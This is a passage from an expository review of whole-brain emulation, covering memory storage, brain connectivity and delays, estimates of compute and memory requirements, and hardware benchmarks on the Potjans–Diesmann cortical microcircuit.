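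Long-term memories must depend on something stable. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, point out that patients keep their memories after surgery that involves deeply cooling the body and stopping circulation, which can silence the brain's electrical activity. Drugs that block protein production disrupt a memory if given around the time of learning, but do not affect recall if given six or more days later.

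Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also surveyed 312 neuroscientists, and 70.5% agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths. Respondents agreed less about which physical details matter. Most thought that reading a memory from a preserved brain would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. Only 12% of the invited memory specialists and 7% of the other invited neuroscientists responded, so the percentages may not represent the field.

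Some researchers doubt that synapses store memories. *Commentary “Reinstatement of long-term memory following erasure”* (Trettenbrein, 2015) discusses experiments on cultured neurons from the sea slug *Aplysia* that led Chen and colleagues to question the synaptic theory. If memories are stored in molecules inside neurons, a scan will have to capture those molecules. The brain still wouldn't be a machine with shared memory, because other neurons can't access those molecules directly.

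A single memory also involves many parts of the brain. *Synaptic Clustering and Memory Formation* describes experiments by Karl Lashley, who trained rats to solve mazes and then damaged different parts of their cortex. Damage to any of these parts impaired their memory, so he concluded that memories are spread indiscriminately throughout the brain.

Newer methods show a more selective pattern. In *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* (2022), Roy, Park and colleagues taught mice to fear a place by shocking them there. The mice carried genes that let the team permanently label neurons active during a chosen period. The team counted labelled cells in 247 brain regions, comparing 10 mice labelled during learning, 9 labelled during recall and 7 that stayed in their home cages. In 117 regions, both learning and recall activated significantly more neurons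 than staying in the cage.

This activity alone doesn't prove that a region stores the memory, because a frightened mouse also breathes, moves and looks around differently. Roy and colleagues therefore put the mice in a harmless place and used light to reactivate neurons in 12 regions that had been labelled during learning. The mice froze as if they remembered the shock when this was done in nine of the regions, but not in the primary visual cortex, the part of the touch cortex that handles whiskers, or one part of the thalamus. Activating randomly labelled neurons in those nine regions didn't make the mice freeze.

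These regions needn't each hold a complete copy of the memory. Stimulating one may activate the others through their connections, and the team found that reactivating several groups together produced stronger recall than reactivating fewer. A machine that gave each brain area its own processors would therefore have to spread even this simple memory across many of them. The processors would recall it by exchanging spikes, without needing to read each other's synapses.

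### The nearest thing to a common store

Memory seems to depend on more than the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus from both sides of the brain of a patient known as H.M., to treat his epilepsy. H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he kept many memories from before the operation and could still learn new skills. In one task he practised tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, and he improved from day to day without remembering that he had done it before.

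The hippocampus helps to form memories of events but doesn't hold everything the brain knows. A common view is that it stores something like an index, which helps the cortex reactivate the pattern of activity for an event. Even on this view, the rest of the brain gets information from the hippocampus only through spikes, not by reading it directly.

Working memory, which holds a telephone number long enough to dial it, is another candidate, but it doesn't seem to occupy one place. In 2009, Harrison and Tong asked people to remember which of two striped patterns they had seen. While people held the pattern in mind, the researchers could tell which one it was with more than 80% accuracy from activity in the early visual areas. So at least some of what we hold in mind stays in the areas that process it. Sandberg and Bostrom say that some working memory may exist only as ongoing activity, in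 which case a scan of brain structure would lose it.

The closest analogy to shared memory comes from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. Baars drew on "blackboard" programs in artificial intelligence, in which specialised routines read from and write to a common data structure. He proposed that many specialised processes work unconsciously, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that broadcasts it to the other processes. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues proposed a biological version, in which neurons with long fibres, especially in the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain, broadcast the information. When information enters the workspace, the activity of these neurons rises suddenly and spreads, which Dehaene and his colleagues call ignition.

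*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a large test of this version by the Cogitate Consortium. Supporters of both theories and neutral researchers agreed in advance on the predictions and the criteria for failure. The neutral researchers then collected and analysed the data.

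The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each, and watched for occasional targets. The teams studied 120 of them with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the magnetic fields of brain activity. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

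If the prefrontal cortex broadcasts what a person sees, its activity should contain that information. A computer could distinguish faces from objects with about 70% accuracy using the prefrontal electrodes, compared with over 95% using electrodes further back. But it could not tell which way a face was turned from prefrontal activity recorded by either electrodes or MRI. With MEG it was right 35% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and even that small signal may have leaked in from areas further back. Since the participants could see which way the faces pointed, the prefrontal cortex may broadcast only some of what people consciously see.

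The workspace theory also predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when images appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of responses. Ferrante and colleagues did find that pattern in visual areas, so their method could detect it.

The evidence on communication was mixed. The workspace theory predicted brief synchrony between the prefrontal cortex and areas that respond to faces or objects, 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after an image appeared. The agreed measure, based on the timing of brain waves, didn't show this synchrony in the electrode data. A measure based on signal strength did, but that analysis was exploratory.

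The consortium declined to call either theory right or wrong. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that supporters of the workspace theory have published their own interpretation. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans to test both theories in mice and non-human primates. The 2025 results count against the proposed role of the prefrontal cortex more than against the general idea of broadcasting, which the experiment couldn't test directly.

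But an emulation wouldn't need shared memory even if the theory were entirely correct. The workspace neurons would send spikes along their fibres, and each area would receive its own copy of the signal after a delay. A program with the right wiring would reproduce this with ordinary messages. The machine's network might need spare capacity, though, because a burst of broadcasting could briefly raise traffic between areas well above average.

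### Connections and delays

Most possible connections in the brain don't exist. If each of 100 trillion synapses linked a different pair of neurons, the chance that one randomly chosen neuron connected to another would be

10¹⁴ / (8.6 × 10¹⁰)² ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸

or about one in 74 million. Two neighbouring cortical neurons have a much better chance, often around one in ten. Lober and colleagues report that the probability falls off over a few hundred micrometres along the cortex, although some species also have patches of connections further away.

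Markov and colleagues measured this pattern in macaques in 2011. They injected eight cortical areas with a tracer that travels backwards along fibres and marks the neurons that send signals to the injected area. About 80% of the marked neurons were in the injected area, 15% in neighbouring areas, and only 3% in distant parts of the cortex. Most of the rest were below the cortex. These figures count neurons rather than synapses or spikes, but they suggest that a machine could keep most traffic local by storing nearby neurons together.

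Longer connections also take more time. Lober and colleagues cite an experiment that electrically stimulated macaque visual areas and timed the responses, which gave an average conduction speed of about 3.5 metres per second. At that speed, a spike takes

0.03 m / 3.5 m/s ≈ 8.6 ms

to travel 30 millimetres. It would take about 29 ms to travel 10 centimetres, compared with 1 ms in the brain's fastest fibres.

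Many models use 0.1 ms as their shortest local delay. This is a modelling choice, but it isn't unrealistic. In 1996, Sabatini and Regehr measured delays of about 0.15 ms at fast synapses in the rat cerebellum at body temperature. Other local connections take much longer, sometimes more than a millisecond.

Keeping each area on its own processors, as Lober and colleagues did, makes exchanges less frequent only if the shortest delay between areas is long. Many areas share a border, and a spike needs only 0.3 ms to travel 1 millimetre at 3.5 metres per second, plus a little time to cross the synapse. Lober and colleagues avoided this problem in their benchmark by setting a minimum delay of 1 ms between areas. An emulation would have to use the delays in the scanned brain, however short.

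### Signals that spikes don't carry

Gap junctions are the biggest obstacle to exchanging data less often, because they have no synaptic delay. According to Hahne, Helias and colleagues (2015), in *A unified framework for spiking and gap-junction interactions*, they occur in many parts of the mammalian brain, including the cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum. The current between neurons i and j is

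I = g(V_i − V_j)

where V_i and V_j are the neurons' voltages and g is the strength of the junction. A processor simulating one of the neurons therefore needs to know the voltage of both.

A simple program can exchange voltages at every time step and treat them as constant until the next. Hahne and colleagues simulated two identical neurons joined by a gap junction and showed that this method causes errors. The neurons' voltages should always be equal, so no current should flow, and they should behave as if the junction weren't there. But with a step of 0.1 ms, the simulated spikes had visibly shifted after only one second of brain time.

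Their solution lets processors go back to communicating once per minimum delay. Each processor starts by guessing that its neighbours' voltages will stay constant for the whole interval and calculates how its own neurons would respond. The processors then exchange these voltage curves and repeat the calculation with them, until the curves stop changing much. The error after k rounds is at most

(CT)^k / k!

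times the error in the first guess, where T is the length of the interval and C depends on how strongly the neurons affect one another. If CT is 1, five rounds reduce the error to less than 1% of its original size. The price is that the processors have to update the neurons several times for each interval.

Gap junctions are also few and local. *Efficient Communication in Distributed Simulations of Spiking Neuronal Networks With Gap Junctions* (Jordan, Helias and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that a cortical cell has them with about 60 neighbours, all within 500 micrometres. These junctions mainly join inhibitory neurons of the same type. Jordan and colleagues made a simulation of about 600,000 neurons more than 20 times as fast by sending voltages only to the computing processes that needed them. Their test network was unusually simple, with no chemical synapses and each neuron connected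 to its nearest neighbours in a ring.

A machine could avoid much of this communication by giving each processor a compact patch of cortex. The human cortex covers about a quarter of a square metre, enough for 2,500 patches measuring 10 by 10 millimetres. Only neurons within 0.5 mm of a patch's edge could have gap junctions with another patch, and that strip is 19% of the patch's area. If neurons were assigned to processors in rotation, nearly all gap junctions would connect neurons on different processors.

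Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, are chemicals that change how neurons respond to other signals. Some spread through the fluid around the cells. Sandberg and Bostrom cite simulations in which dopamine released at one synapse could be detected up to 20 micrometres away and had a half-life of 100 ms. Nitric oxide, a gas that passes easily through membranes, can travel 100 to 200 micrometres.

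A program could represent such a chemical by dividing the brain into small cubes and storing the chemical's concentration in each. All the neurons in a cube could read this number, and those that released the chemical would change it, so it would work like a small shared memory. With cubes 0.1 mm wide, a brain of 1.4 litres would need 1.4 billion numbers for each chemical, far fewer than its 100 trillion synapses. Processors could update slowly changing concentrations much less often than voltages. Hormones in the blood reach the whole brain, but their levels change over seconds or longer, so each processor could keep its own copy of them.

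For neuromodulators, the biology may be harder than the computing. Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 known neuromodulators in 2008 and thought it very likely that an emulation would also need some that were still unknown. Zanichelli and colleagues report that most models still leave out neuromodulation and that researchers can measure few of these chemicals at scale.

Neurons can also affect one another through electric fields. When many cells are active, currents in the surrounding fluid slightly change the voltages of their neighbours. In 2011, Anastassiou and colleagues applied weak fields to neurons in slices of rat cortex. The fields changed the cells' voltages by less than half a millivolt but still influenced when the cells fired, especially when the fields varied slowly. It is unclear whether this affects behaviour, and Sandberg and Bostrom rate it only as "possible" that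 an emulation would need to include such effects.

If it did, they estimate that the program would have to divide the brain into about 1.4 trillion compartments, each about 10 micrometres wide. These would need around 10 terabytes of memory and about as much processing as a detailed model of every neuron and its supporting cells. Each compartment's field would depend on the fields of the compartments around it, with no useful delay, so processors handling neighbouring tissue would have to communicate very often.

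### Several layouts for the same brain

These anatomical facts favour different ways of dividing the work. Long delays between areas are a reason to keep each area together, while gap junctions and electric fields are a reason to divide the tissue into compact patches, even where these cross an area's borders. Assigning neurons in rotation still balances the load. The best choice depends on how quickly a particular machine calculates, reads its memory and sends messages.

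The brain's layout is a response to limits that computers don't have. For example, an idle processor core can take over another core's work, but neurons can't do this for each other. Anatomy determines which neurons, connections and delays the model has to contain, and perhaps which chemicals and electric fields, but not which processor has to simulate them.

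## Calculated requirements: operations, memory and data traffic

The best way to divide a brain among processors depends on how much the processors have to calculate, store and move. Researchers estimate these amounts by multiplication:

operations per second = number of parts × operations per update × updates per second

memory = number of parts × bytes per part

The simulated parts can be neurons, synapses, compartments or molecules, depending on the level of detail. The machine can update them at every time step or only when a spike arrives. Memory traffic is the amount of memory multiplied by the number of times per second the machine has to read it. Traffic between processors is harder to estimate, because it depends on which processors hold the targets of each spike. Andregg (2023) says in *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?* that estimates often overlook this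 traffic.

### Furber's sketch of 2004

The computer engineer Steve Furber, who later led the design of SpiNNaker, sketched an early parallel machine in *A real-time simulation of the human brain* (2004). He assumed 10¹¹ neurons, each with 10,000 inputs and firing about ten times a second. That makes 10¹⁶ synaptic events a second, which would require 10¹⁷ instructions a second at ten instructions per event. General-purpose processors would soon manage about 10¹⁰ instructions a second, so the simulation would need ten million of them.

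Furber hoped to need far fewer by putting the neural calculations into hardware. His design has 100,000 nodes, each with a gigabyte of memory to simulate a million neurons. By his own assumptions, each node would need ten gigabytes, because he allowed one byte for the strength of each synapse and each neuron has 10,000 synapses.

The neurons on one node would fire ten million spikes a second. Furber put the traffic at about 1 gigabit a second per node, which allows 100 bits for each spike but counts each spike only once, when it leaves the node. If a neuron's 10,000 targets were scattered at random, they would be on about 9,500 different nodes. Every node would then receive about 95 billion spikes a second, or 9.5 terabits. Furber warned that the network would have to exploit locality to avoid bottlenecks.

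### The 2008 estimates

Sandberg and Bostrom calculated what a human brain would need at most of their eleven levels of detail:

| Level of detail | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹³ connections between 10⁸ groups | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁵ connections between 10¹¹ neurons | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments, 10 variables each | 10,000 | 10²² |
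| Metabolites | 10¹⁶ compartments, 100 metabolites each | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| Proteins | 10¹⁶ compartments, 1,000 proteins and metabolites each | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| States of proteins | 10 states for each protein | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ |
| Locations of proteins | 100 states or locations for each protein | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ |
| Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |

These figures are rough, and the one for spiking neurons doesn't quite follow from its inputs. With 10¹⁵ connections, ten operations per connection at each step and a thousand steps a second, the total is 10¹⁹ operations a second, not 10¹⁸.

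The estimates vary so widely because finer models have more parts and need shorter time steps. A model of single molecules has ten billion times as many parts as the model of spiking neurons has connections, and it takes 10¹⁵ steps a second instead of a thousand. Those two differences account for 22 of the 25 orders of magnitude between the estimates.

Memory doesn't always grow as fast as the number of operations. Going from spiking neurons to electrophysiology multiplies the operations by 10,000 but increases the memory by only a quarter, because the spiking model needs eight bytes per connection and the electrophysiology model needs ten per compartment.

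Sandberg and Bostrom also collected other people's estimates, which vary partly because they measure different things. The psychologist Thomas Landauer used memory experiments to estimate how much a person remembers. He calculated that people learn about two bits a second while awake, which comes to less than 200 megabytes in a lifetime. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computing might do the same job as a brain. He compared the retina with image-processing programs and scaled the result up to the whole brain, which gave 10¹⁴ instructions a second. An emulation also has to reproduce the brain's mechanism, so it could need far more.

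One memory figure in this collection, 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits, is wrong. It is meant to cover 10¹¹ neurons with 10,000 compartments each and 14 one-byte values per compartment, but those inputs multiply to 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits, or 14,000 terabytes. The wrong figure is larger than the table's estimate for tracking every molecule, and Zanichelli and colleagues repeat it as the top of the 2008 range for storage.

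### The 2025 estimates

Zanichelli and colleagues made new estimates for two kinds of model. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The other divides each neuron into five compartments with Hodgkin–Huxley ion channels, and its synapses grow temporarily weaker or stronger with use.

For a mouse, they estimate 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. Emulating the whole brain therefore takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single recent graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations at once, can work that fast. But such chips hold at most 288 gigabytes, so the emulation would need four to seven of them for memory alone.

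If emulating a human neuron took as much computation and memory as emulating a mouse neuron, 86 billion of them would need between 2.6 × 10¹⁶ and 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). These figures are rough because the number of synapses per neuron differs between species. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a human emulation would need a very large cluster, but one no larger than the largest AI systems. They cite xAI's Colossus cluster, whose 100,000 GPUs could in theory do 10²⁰ operations a second.

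The 2008 figure for electrophysiology is about 30,000 times higher than the top of this range. Much of the gap exists because Sandberg and Bostrom allowed 10,000 compartments per neuron instead of five.

The two reports give very different estimates of how much computation event-driven simulation would save because they compare it with different baselines. Zanichelli and colleagues expect it to save several orders of magnitude compared with a program that updates every synapse 10,000 times a second. If a synapse receives one spike a second, nearly all of those updates are unnecessary. Sandberg and Bostrom's fixed-step program updates each synapse only when a spike arrives, so it already avoids most of them.

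With a program like that, point neurons need little arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron for one millisecond takes 4 to 40 operations. For 86 billion neurons in real time, that is between 3.4 × 10¹⁴ and 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 10¹⁴ synaptic events add a few hundred trillion more. In theory, one to four of the GPUs in Colossus could do this arithmetic in real time, but they don't have enough memory to store the synapses.

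### A worked example

Suppose each synapse takes up 7 bytes. Three could identify the receiving neuron among those on the same processor, two could store the synapse's strength, and two its delay and type. The memory for 10¹⁴ synapses is then

10¹⁴ × 7 bytes = 700 terabytes

If every neuron fires once a second, the machine has to read each synapse once a second, so the memory traffic is 700 terabytes a second.

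Now suppose that each processor has 32 gigabytes of fast memory and can read it at 4 terabytes a second. The number of processors needed is

for bandwidth: 700 / 4 = 175

for capacity: 700,000 / 32 ≈ 22,000

A processor can read its entire memory in 8 milliseconds, or 125 times a second, but the simulation needs to read each synapse only once a second. Memory capacity therefore determines how many processors the machine needs, unless the neurons fire more than 125 times a second on average or the emulation runs more than 125 times faster than a living brain. With ten times as many synapses, both storage and data traffic would require ten times as many processors, so the thresholds of 125 would stay the same.

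So the figure of 22,000 depends as much on how manufacturers package memory as on the brain. If each processor had 4 terabytes of equally fast memory, 175 would be enough. With slower servers that each hold 2 terabytes and read it at half a terabyte a second, it would take 350 to hold the data and 1,400 to read it fast enough.

These bandwidth figures are optimistic. Processors usually fetch memory in blocks, often of 64 bytes. If a spike needs only one 7-byte synapse from each block, the traffic rises to 6,400 terabytes a second, which would take 1,600 of the fast processors.

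The neurons also add traffic. At 16 bytes each, they take up only 1.4 terabytes, but the program uses them at every step. Fetching them from main memory 10,000 times a second would move about 14,000 terabytes a second, twenty times the synapse traffic in the original calculation. With 22,000 processors, though, each processor's share is only 63 megabytes, much of which might fit in cache.

### What learning adds

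Neither 2025 model includes long-term plasticity, the lasting changes in synapses that underlie learning, so neither could form new long-term memories. Under a common rule for such changes, called spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron fires up to tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if they fire in the opposite order.

To apply this rule, a simulator has to store some record of recent spikes as well as the strength of each synapse. It must store the strength precisely, or small changes will be lost in rounding. *Extremely Scalable Spiking Neuronal Network Simulation Code* (Jordan, Ippen and colleagues, 2018) calculates that storing two high-precision numbers per synapse, or 16 bytes, takes 1.6 petabytes for 10¹⁴ synapses. That would fill the memory of 50,000 of the processors in the example.

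Traffic rises even more, because the processor has to write the new values back. Reading and rewriting 16 bytes for every synaptic event moves 3,200 terabytes a second, enough to occupy 800 processors. The rule also applies to all of a neuron's incoming synapses when that neuron fires. If the program updates them immediately, the traffic doubles to 6,400 terabytes a second. It can avoid the extra reads and writes by keeping a short list of the receiving neuron's spikes and working out their effect on each synapse when the next spike reaches it.

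Memory capacity is still the tighter limit in all these cases, but some forms of plasticity could change that. In some models, the strength of a synapse depends on the calcium flowing into the cell. If the program had to update all the synapses every 0.1 ms, the traffic would reach 32 million terabytes a second. The machine would then need eight million processors to provide enough bandwidth, compared with 50,000 to provide enough memory. A program can skip most of these updates if the calcium decays by a simple formula between spikes, but not if it depends continuously on the neuron's voltage.

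Learning is a second reason an emulation couldn't regenerate its synapses as Izhikevich's program did, since that method works only if the synapses never change.

### The cost of dividing the memory

Splitting the synapses among thousands of processors also makes them harder to find when a neuron fires. NEST, a widely used simulator for networks of point neurons, stores each synapse in the process that simulates the receiving neuron. In the version that Jordan and colleagues set out to replace, every process received the identity number of every neuron that had fired, then checked a table for that neuron's targets among the neurons it simulated.

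The table needed at least one bit for every neuron in the network, even those with no targets there. For a human brain, that is

86 × 10⁹ bits / 8 ≈ 11 gigabytes

in every process. Nodes of the K computer, a Japanese supercomputer that Jordan and colleagues used, had 16 gigabytes of memory each, with about 13 available for the simulation. In the worked example, these bits would take up a third of every processor's memory. Using more processors wouldn't help, because each new one would need its own 11 gigabytes.

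Most of this space would record that a neuron has no targets on a given processor. With 10¹⁴ randomly placed synapses, a neuron has about 1,160 targets spread over 22,000 processors, so the chance that a given processor holds any of them is only about 5%. Each processor would still have to look up all 86 billion spikes for every second of brain time, and about 95% of these lookups would find nothing.

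Jordan and colleagues solved this by giving the sending process a list of the locations of its neurons' targets. Each 8-byte entry contains the target's process and the exact position of the synapse there. When a neuron fires, its process sends messages only to the processes listed for that neuron, and they can go straight to the right synapse. Processes no longer need a table that covers the whole network.

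In the worked example, nearly every synapse would need its own list entry, so the lists would fill almost 800 terabytes, more than the synapses themselves. Not all of this is extra memory, because the old table also contained a pointer for each neuron that had local targets. Unlike the old bits, the lists get shorter on each processor as the number of processors rises.

Sending spikes only where they are needed also reduces network traffic. Each processor in the example would receive about 36 gigabytes a second, at 8 bytes per message entry, compared with about 430 gigabytes a second under the old scheme, at 5 bytes per identity number. The new rate is still nearly 300 gigabits a second because the calculation assumes that each neuron's targets are scattered at random across processors. Jordan and colleagues also tested their method on random networks, as a worst case. If most of a neuron's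 targets were on a few processors, the program could send one entry to each of those processors instead of one for each synapse.

### Memory bandwidth and network latency

Cremonesi and Schürmann (2019), in *Telling neuronal apples from oranges*, studied which part of a machine limits its speed. They predicted running times by adding up the time spent calculating, moving data between memory and the cores, and sending messages. Their reference machine was a cluster of 18-core Intel processors.

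The comparison covers three published models. The Brunel model has point neurons, and each arriving spike adds a fixed amount of current. The Simplified model also has point neurons, but a spike opens channels whose current depends on the receiving neuron's voltage, so the program has to recalculate the current at every step. The Reconstructed model has the same kind of synapse as the Simplified model, but its neurons have realistic branches.

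All three models used up the memory bandwidth before they used all 18 cores. The cores on a chip share one path to main memory, so using more of them adds arithmetic capacity but no bandwidth. The Simplified and Reconstructed models reached the limit with similarly few cores, even though their neurons are very different, while the Brunel model needed more cores to reach it. The type of synapse therefore mattered more than the shape of the neuron.

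A program can reduce traffic from main memory by taking one neuron through every step up to the minimum delay before moving to the next, instead of advancing all the neurons one step at a time. The neuron's data then stays in cache after the first step. With a minimum delay of 1 ms and steps of 0.1 ms, the processor reads the data from main memory once instead of ten times. The Simplified model gains nothing from this, because its minimum delay is a single step.

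With this ordering, Cremonesi and Schürmann predicted that one processor could simulate about 39,000 neurons of the Brunel model in real time, 790 of the Simplified model or four of the Reconstructed model. At those rates, 86 billion neurons would need 2.2 million processors with the Brunel model and 22 billion with the Reconstructed model, before counting communication. The Brunel figure is a hundred times higher than the one in the worked example because these processors read main memory at only about 0.1 terabytes a second and the Brunel model has many more synapses per neuron than the example.

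In these conditions, memory bandwidth accounted for almost all the running time of the two point-neuron models and about 60% of the Reconstructed model's. Arithmetic and transfers between caches took most of the Reconstructed model's remaining time. If all the data fitted in the smallest and fastest cache, the Brunel model would run about 34 times faster, but the Reconstructed model only 2.4 times faster.

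On large clusters, the main limit became network latency, the delay in delivering even a very short message. On ten processes, a large Brunel network was predicted to run about 10,000 times faster than a Reconstructed one. On the largest clusters, the predicted difference fell to about a hundredfold because message delays took up more of the run time for both models.

Cremonesi and Schürmann found that network bandwidth was never the main limit when they compared cluster sizes, but Zanichelli and colleagues name it as a major bottleneck. These claims may apply to different conditions. The largest fixed network Cremonesi and Schürmann tested had 100 million neurons, about a thousandth of a human brain. They also found that bandwidth becomes more of a limit, and latency less of one, as firing rates rise.

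In the worked example, the volume of data and the number of messages could both matter. Each processor receives 36 gigabytes a second in total, which is a heavy load, but it arrives in small messages. If the minimum delay is 1 ms, each exchange brings about 200 spikes, or 1.6 kilobytes, from each of the other processors. With a minimum delay of 0.1 ms, it would bring only about 20 spikes from each, and most of the time would go on sending tiny messages.

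### Faster arithmetic than memory

Hardware trends have made the imbalance worse. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled every two years over the past few decades, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6 every two years and bandwidth between chips by a factor of 1.4. At these rates, arithmetic speed grows by a factor of about 240 in ten years, memory bandwidth by 10 and bandwidth between chips by 5.

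Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than processing speed. In 2004, Japan's Earth Simulator could do 41 trillion operations a second and had 10 terabytes of memory, or about a quarter of a byte for each operation per second. El Capitan, an American supercomputer that entered service in 2024, does 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and has 5.4 petabytes of memory, or about 0.003 bytes for each operation per second.

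The point-neuron model in the worked example needs between 0.2 and 1.3 bytes for each operation per second, so the Earth Simulator's balance suited it better than El Capitan's does. El Capitan could hold the model's 700 terabytes several times over, but most of its arithmetic units would be idle. More detailed neuron models would make better use of such a machine. Judging by the figures for the mouse, the five-compartment model needs only about 0.0075 bytes for each operation per second.

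These trends don't show how latency will change. A faster link can carry more data per second, but signals still take time to cross the machine and pass through its switches.

### The missing level of detail

All these calculations depend on the chosen model, and nobody knows which model would be good enough. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that even their five-compartment neurons may be too simple, since realistic ones might need hundreds of compartments. Both of their models also leave out neuromodulators and glia, the brain's supporting cells. On the other hand, Sandberg and Bostrom point out that algorithmic shortcuts could greatly reduce the computation the updates need.

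The 2025 estimates also cover only the requirements for running an emulation. Researchers would first have to fit the model to measurements of the brain, which could mean running it many times with different settings. Zanichelli and colleagues found too little evidence to estimate the requirements for this step.

A bigger computer wouldn't by itself show how much detail an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest building a model at the highest possible resolution and then simplifying it until its behaviour noticeably changes. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with nematode worms, zebrafish larvae and fruit flies, where researchers can collect detailed data on both wiring and activity in the same animal.

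## Benchmarks: one cortical circuit on many kinds of machine

Since 2018, research teams have run the same model of a small piece of cortex on ordinary servers, graphics processors, FPGAs and purpose-built chips. These runs test how well a real machine handles irregular spikes and scattered data, which calculated requirements can only estimate. The fastest full-size run so far used four AI chips whose cores share no memory.

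### The Potjans–Diesmann microcircuit

Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann designed the model to represent every neuron and synapse beneath one square millimetre of cortex. It has 77,169 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and about 300 million synapses, an average of 3,880 per neuron. The neurons form four layers, each with an excitatory and an inhibitory population. Spikes from excitatory neurons make other neurons more likely to fire, and spikes from inhibitory neurons make them less likely to. The connection probabilities between populations come largely from experiments on rats and cats, but the program randomly picks which individual neurons to connect.

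The neurons fire 3.2 times a second on average, so one second of brain time contains

77,169 × 3.2 × 3,880 ≈ 960 million synaptic events

A single core would need about 96 seconds at 100 nanoseconds per event, the earlier estimate for a core that waits for main memory on every event. The minimum delay equals the 0.1 ms time step, so a parallel machine has to exchange spikes after every step.

Older models of this kind had fewer synapses per neuron than real cortex, and nobody could be sure how much that changed their activity. The microcircuit has as many as real cortex. It is also a hard test for its size because, as Senk and colleagues note, larger models are less densely connected.

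Running the same model on every machine is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of architectures. Each machine's firing rates, spike irregularity and correlations between neurons should match reference data, though its individual spikes don't have to. Without this check, a team could gain speed by calculating less accurately. A shared benchmark is especially useful for custom hardware. *Building on models* explains that these systems lack the standard layers of software that ordinary processors have, so their performance depends on how engineers fit each problem to the machine.

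Schöfmann and colleagues collected the best results for each kind of machine:

| Machine | Year | Real-time factor | Energy per synaptic event (nanojoules) | What the energy figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 2019 | 1.00 | 601 | Whole system, including fans |
| CPU cluster, two servers | 2022 | 0.53 | 480 | Both servers |
| One graphics processor | 2023 | 0.27 | 74 | Whole workstation |
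| neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 2023 | 0.05 | 48 | FPGA boards and their memory |
| Four Graphcore IPUs | 2026 | 0.044 | 13 | The chips only |

All of these machines are parallel. The two servers have 256 cores between them, and even a single graphics processor contains thousands of arithmetic units.

### How far the results are comparable

Software alone can greatly change the speed. SpiNNaker ran the circuit 20 times slower than real time in 2018 and in real time a year later, using the same type of chip. The twofold gap between the servers and the graphics processor is much smaller, so it may reflect the programs as much as the hardware.

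The chips also come from different generations. SpiNNaker's chips are made with a 130-nanometre process, the FPGAs with a 28-nanometre one, the servers' processors with 7 and the graphics processor with 5. Senk and colleagues found that on conventional processors, halving the process size makes the simulation about four times as fast, which roughly matches the increase in the number of transistors that fit on a chip. SpiNNaker and the FPGA cluster, which use the oldest processes, are much faster than they would be if they followed that trend.

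If the FPGA design followed the same trend, it would reach 100 times real time at about 12.5 nanometres. But communication would also have to speed up, because the machine would have only one microsecond to compute each 0.1 ms step of simulated time, and a message between two servers takes about half a microsecond even on a modern link. Graphics processors have another fixed delay, because the main processor has to launch several small programs on them in every step. Senk and colleagues calculate that these launches alone would limit one leading simulator to about ten times real time.

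The energy figures are the least comparable. Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019), in *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware*, measured SpiNNaker at the wall socket for 12 hours at a time. The system used 6.59 kilowatt-hours while simulating and 4.93 while its boards were switched on but idle, so about three quarters of the energy went on keeping the boards switched on. The IPU figure excludes the host computer. Another team reported a lower figure, 9 nanojoules, for a single FPGA, but counted only the chip's own circuits.

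Some teams also made the task easier. They could replace the random background spikes, which stand in for the rest of the brain, with a constant current that takes less computing. An IBM cluster of FPGAs ran the circuit four times faster than real time by regenerating its synapses from random seeds, the same shortcut Izhikevich used.

The benchmark leaves out learning. It also can't test whether each brain area should have its own processors, because the whole circuit fits inside one area. The circuit's wiring is random, so it has no local structure for a machine to exploit.

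### Four chips with private memories

An IPU, or intelligence processing unit, is a chip that Graphcore designed for machine learning. It has 1,472 cores, each with 624 kilobytes of private memory. A core can fetch any item from its own memory in six clock cycles, or about 3 nanoseconds, no matter how scattered the data is.

Four of these chips have 5,888 cores, so each core simulates about 13 neurons. If every core stored the synapses onto its own neurons, a neuron's 3,880 targets would be spread over about 2,800 cores, and each of its spikes would have to reach all of those cores. Schöfmann and colleagues reduced the number of cores each spike has to reach by arranging the cores in a grid of 16 rows and 368 columns.

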